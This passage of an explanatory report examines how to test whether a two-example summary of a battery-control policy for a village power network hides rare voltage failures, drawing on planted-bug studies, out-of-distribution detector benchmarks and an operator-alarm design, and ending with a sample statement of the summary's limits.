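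*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) points out that how fast people find a planted bug depends crucially on which cases they examine, and that earlier evaluations had mostly ignored this.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) suggests improving the test by varying the size of the defect. It trained a new classifier for each rate at which a coloured block revealed the correct class, from 0% to 100% of each class's training images in steps of ten percentage points. The explanation's score rose with the classifier's reliance on the block, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two image collections. The same design would suit a policy, but steps of ten percentage points are much too coarse for rare failures, because the correlation could be strong over the whole range even if defects below 5% went undetected.

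*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) planted nine flaws in models that predict death or dependency, and had a language model look for them by asking for predictions. It found eight of them in all three runs, including a reversed effect of unconsciousness that greatly changed the predictions for only 1% of patients. It missed the ninth in every run, a flaw that had a small effect on 18% of patients. An auditor who can query a model can try any patient, including a rare one, whereas someone reading medoids sees only the days that the clustering selected. This is a reason to give operators a simulator along with the summary.

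### Refer unfamiliar days to a person

Even a well-tested summary sometimes won't apply, so the radius from the coverage check can serve as an alarm threshold. When a day lies farther than 2.6 from both medoids, an operator makes the decision instead of the policy and might throttle the solar plants. The operator's workload would be light, with five alarms a year, about two of them for real failures.

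Timing the alarm is harder, because a window that covers a whole day is complete only at midnight, long after the voltage has broken its limit. The alarm would have to use the morning's solar forecast and battery charge, or compare the first few hours of the day with the same hours of the medoids.

Recent evidence on such alarms is mixed. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a trained policy for LunarLander. The detectors learned from 30 normal episodes and were then tested on nine kinds of fault, with 20 episodes for each kind. Each fault began a third of the way through the episode. The table shows seven of the nine kinds, each with the detector that best separated faulty from normal steps. A separation of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

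| Fault | Separation | Normal steps flagged when 95% of faulty steps are | Average steps until the alarm (334 = never) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Readings jump to a new range | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
| All movements amplified | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Engine increasingly stuck | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Movements gradually amplified | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Delayed readings | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
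| Only the main engine's effect amplified | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

Detectors did very well when the readings looked strange and much worse when the environment responded differently to the policy's actions. New car chargers would probably cause partly the second, harder kind of change, since each voltage might look normal while the same command has a different effect. The alarms were slow partly because the threshold was set cautiously, at the highest score on normal data. Other detectors reacted sooner but separated the faults less well.

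Of the eight detectors, the one closest to a distance from a medoid measures distance from the average state, adjusted for the usual spread. Its average separation was 0.65, against 0.87 for the best detector, which predicts the next state from the current state and action and measures the error. On Tuesday in the battery example, a detector of the second kind could detect that the voltage was rising although the policy had ordered the batteries to charge, while a similarity alarm based on latent vectors would not go off. Prashant and colleagues also score transitions between states, and report up to 17% better detection than earlier methods. They distinguish states that the policy seldom met in training from surroundings that have changed, and designed their detector for both.

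Mittag and colleagues also found that timing can make a detector look better than it is. One detector had a separation of 0.90 because its score rose late in every episode, faulty or not. When they compared faulty steps only with normal steps at the same point in an episode, the separation fell to 0.54. A voltage alarm needs the same check, with faulty and normal steps compared at the same time of day, or it may appear to detect faults when its score simply rises around noon. The study tested one policy in one game, so its ranking of detectors may not carry over to a power network.

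Simple alarms can work well. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses only an episode's average and its similarity to a summary of the training data. It reports average accuracy about 5 percentage points above strong competitors, with roughly a 600th of the computation. For the village, the medoids could serve as that summary, but an average over the whole day would again come too late to prevent a failure on that day.

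### A statement to accompany the summary

The results of these checks fit on half a page, which the company can print beside the two medoids. In this version, the analyst has also tested 300 further days after choosing the radius:

> These two examples come from 1,000 recorded days on the present network. They are meant to cover midday surpluses from −3 to 15 units and any morning battery charge. The record has almost no days with a surplus between 3 and 7, and none with car chargers, missing batteries or a rewired line, so the examples give no evidence about those last three conditions. The mild example represents 600 days, all within the voltage limit. The sunny example represents 400 days, and the voltage broke the limit on five of them (1.25%). On all five, the surplus was 14 and the batteries filled early; their charts are attached. Of 300 later days, four were more than 2.6 units from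 both examples, and one of those four was a failure. The other 296 had no failures, so the failure rate within that distance is at most 1.0% with 95% confidence, assuming independent days and no change in the weather pattern or the network. Using three to eight clusters still gives no example of a failure. Using nine does, as does using three if the clustering takes account of the surplus left over. When the analyst altered the policy in a test so that it failed on 1% of days, neither example changed. Two safe examples are therefore not evidence that the policy is safe on every sunny day. If the morning forecast is more than 2.6 units from both examples, an operator decides whether to throttle the solar plants. This should happen about five times a year. If it happens five times in a month, the company will stop relying on the summary until it has tested the policy again.
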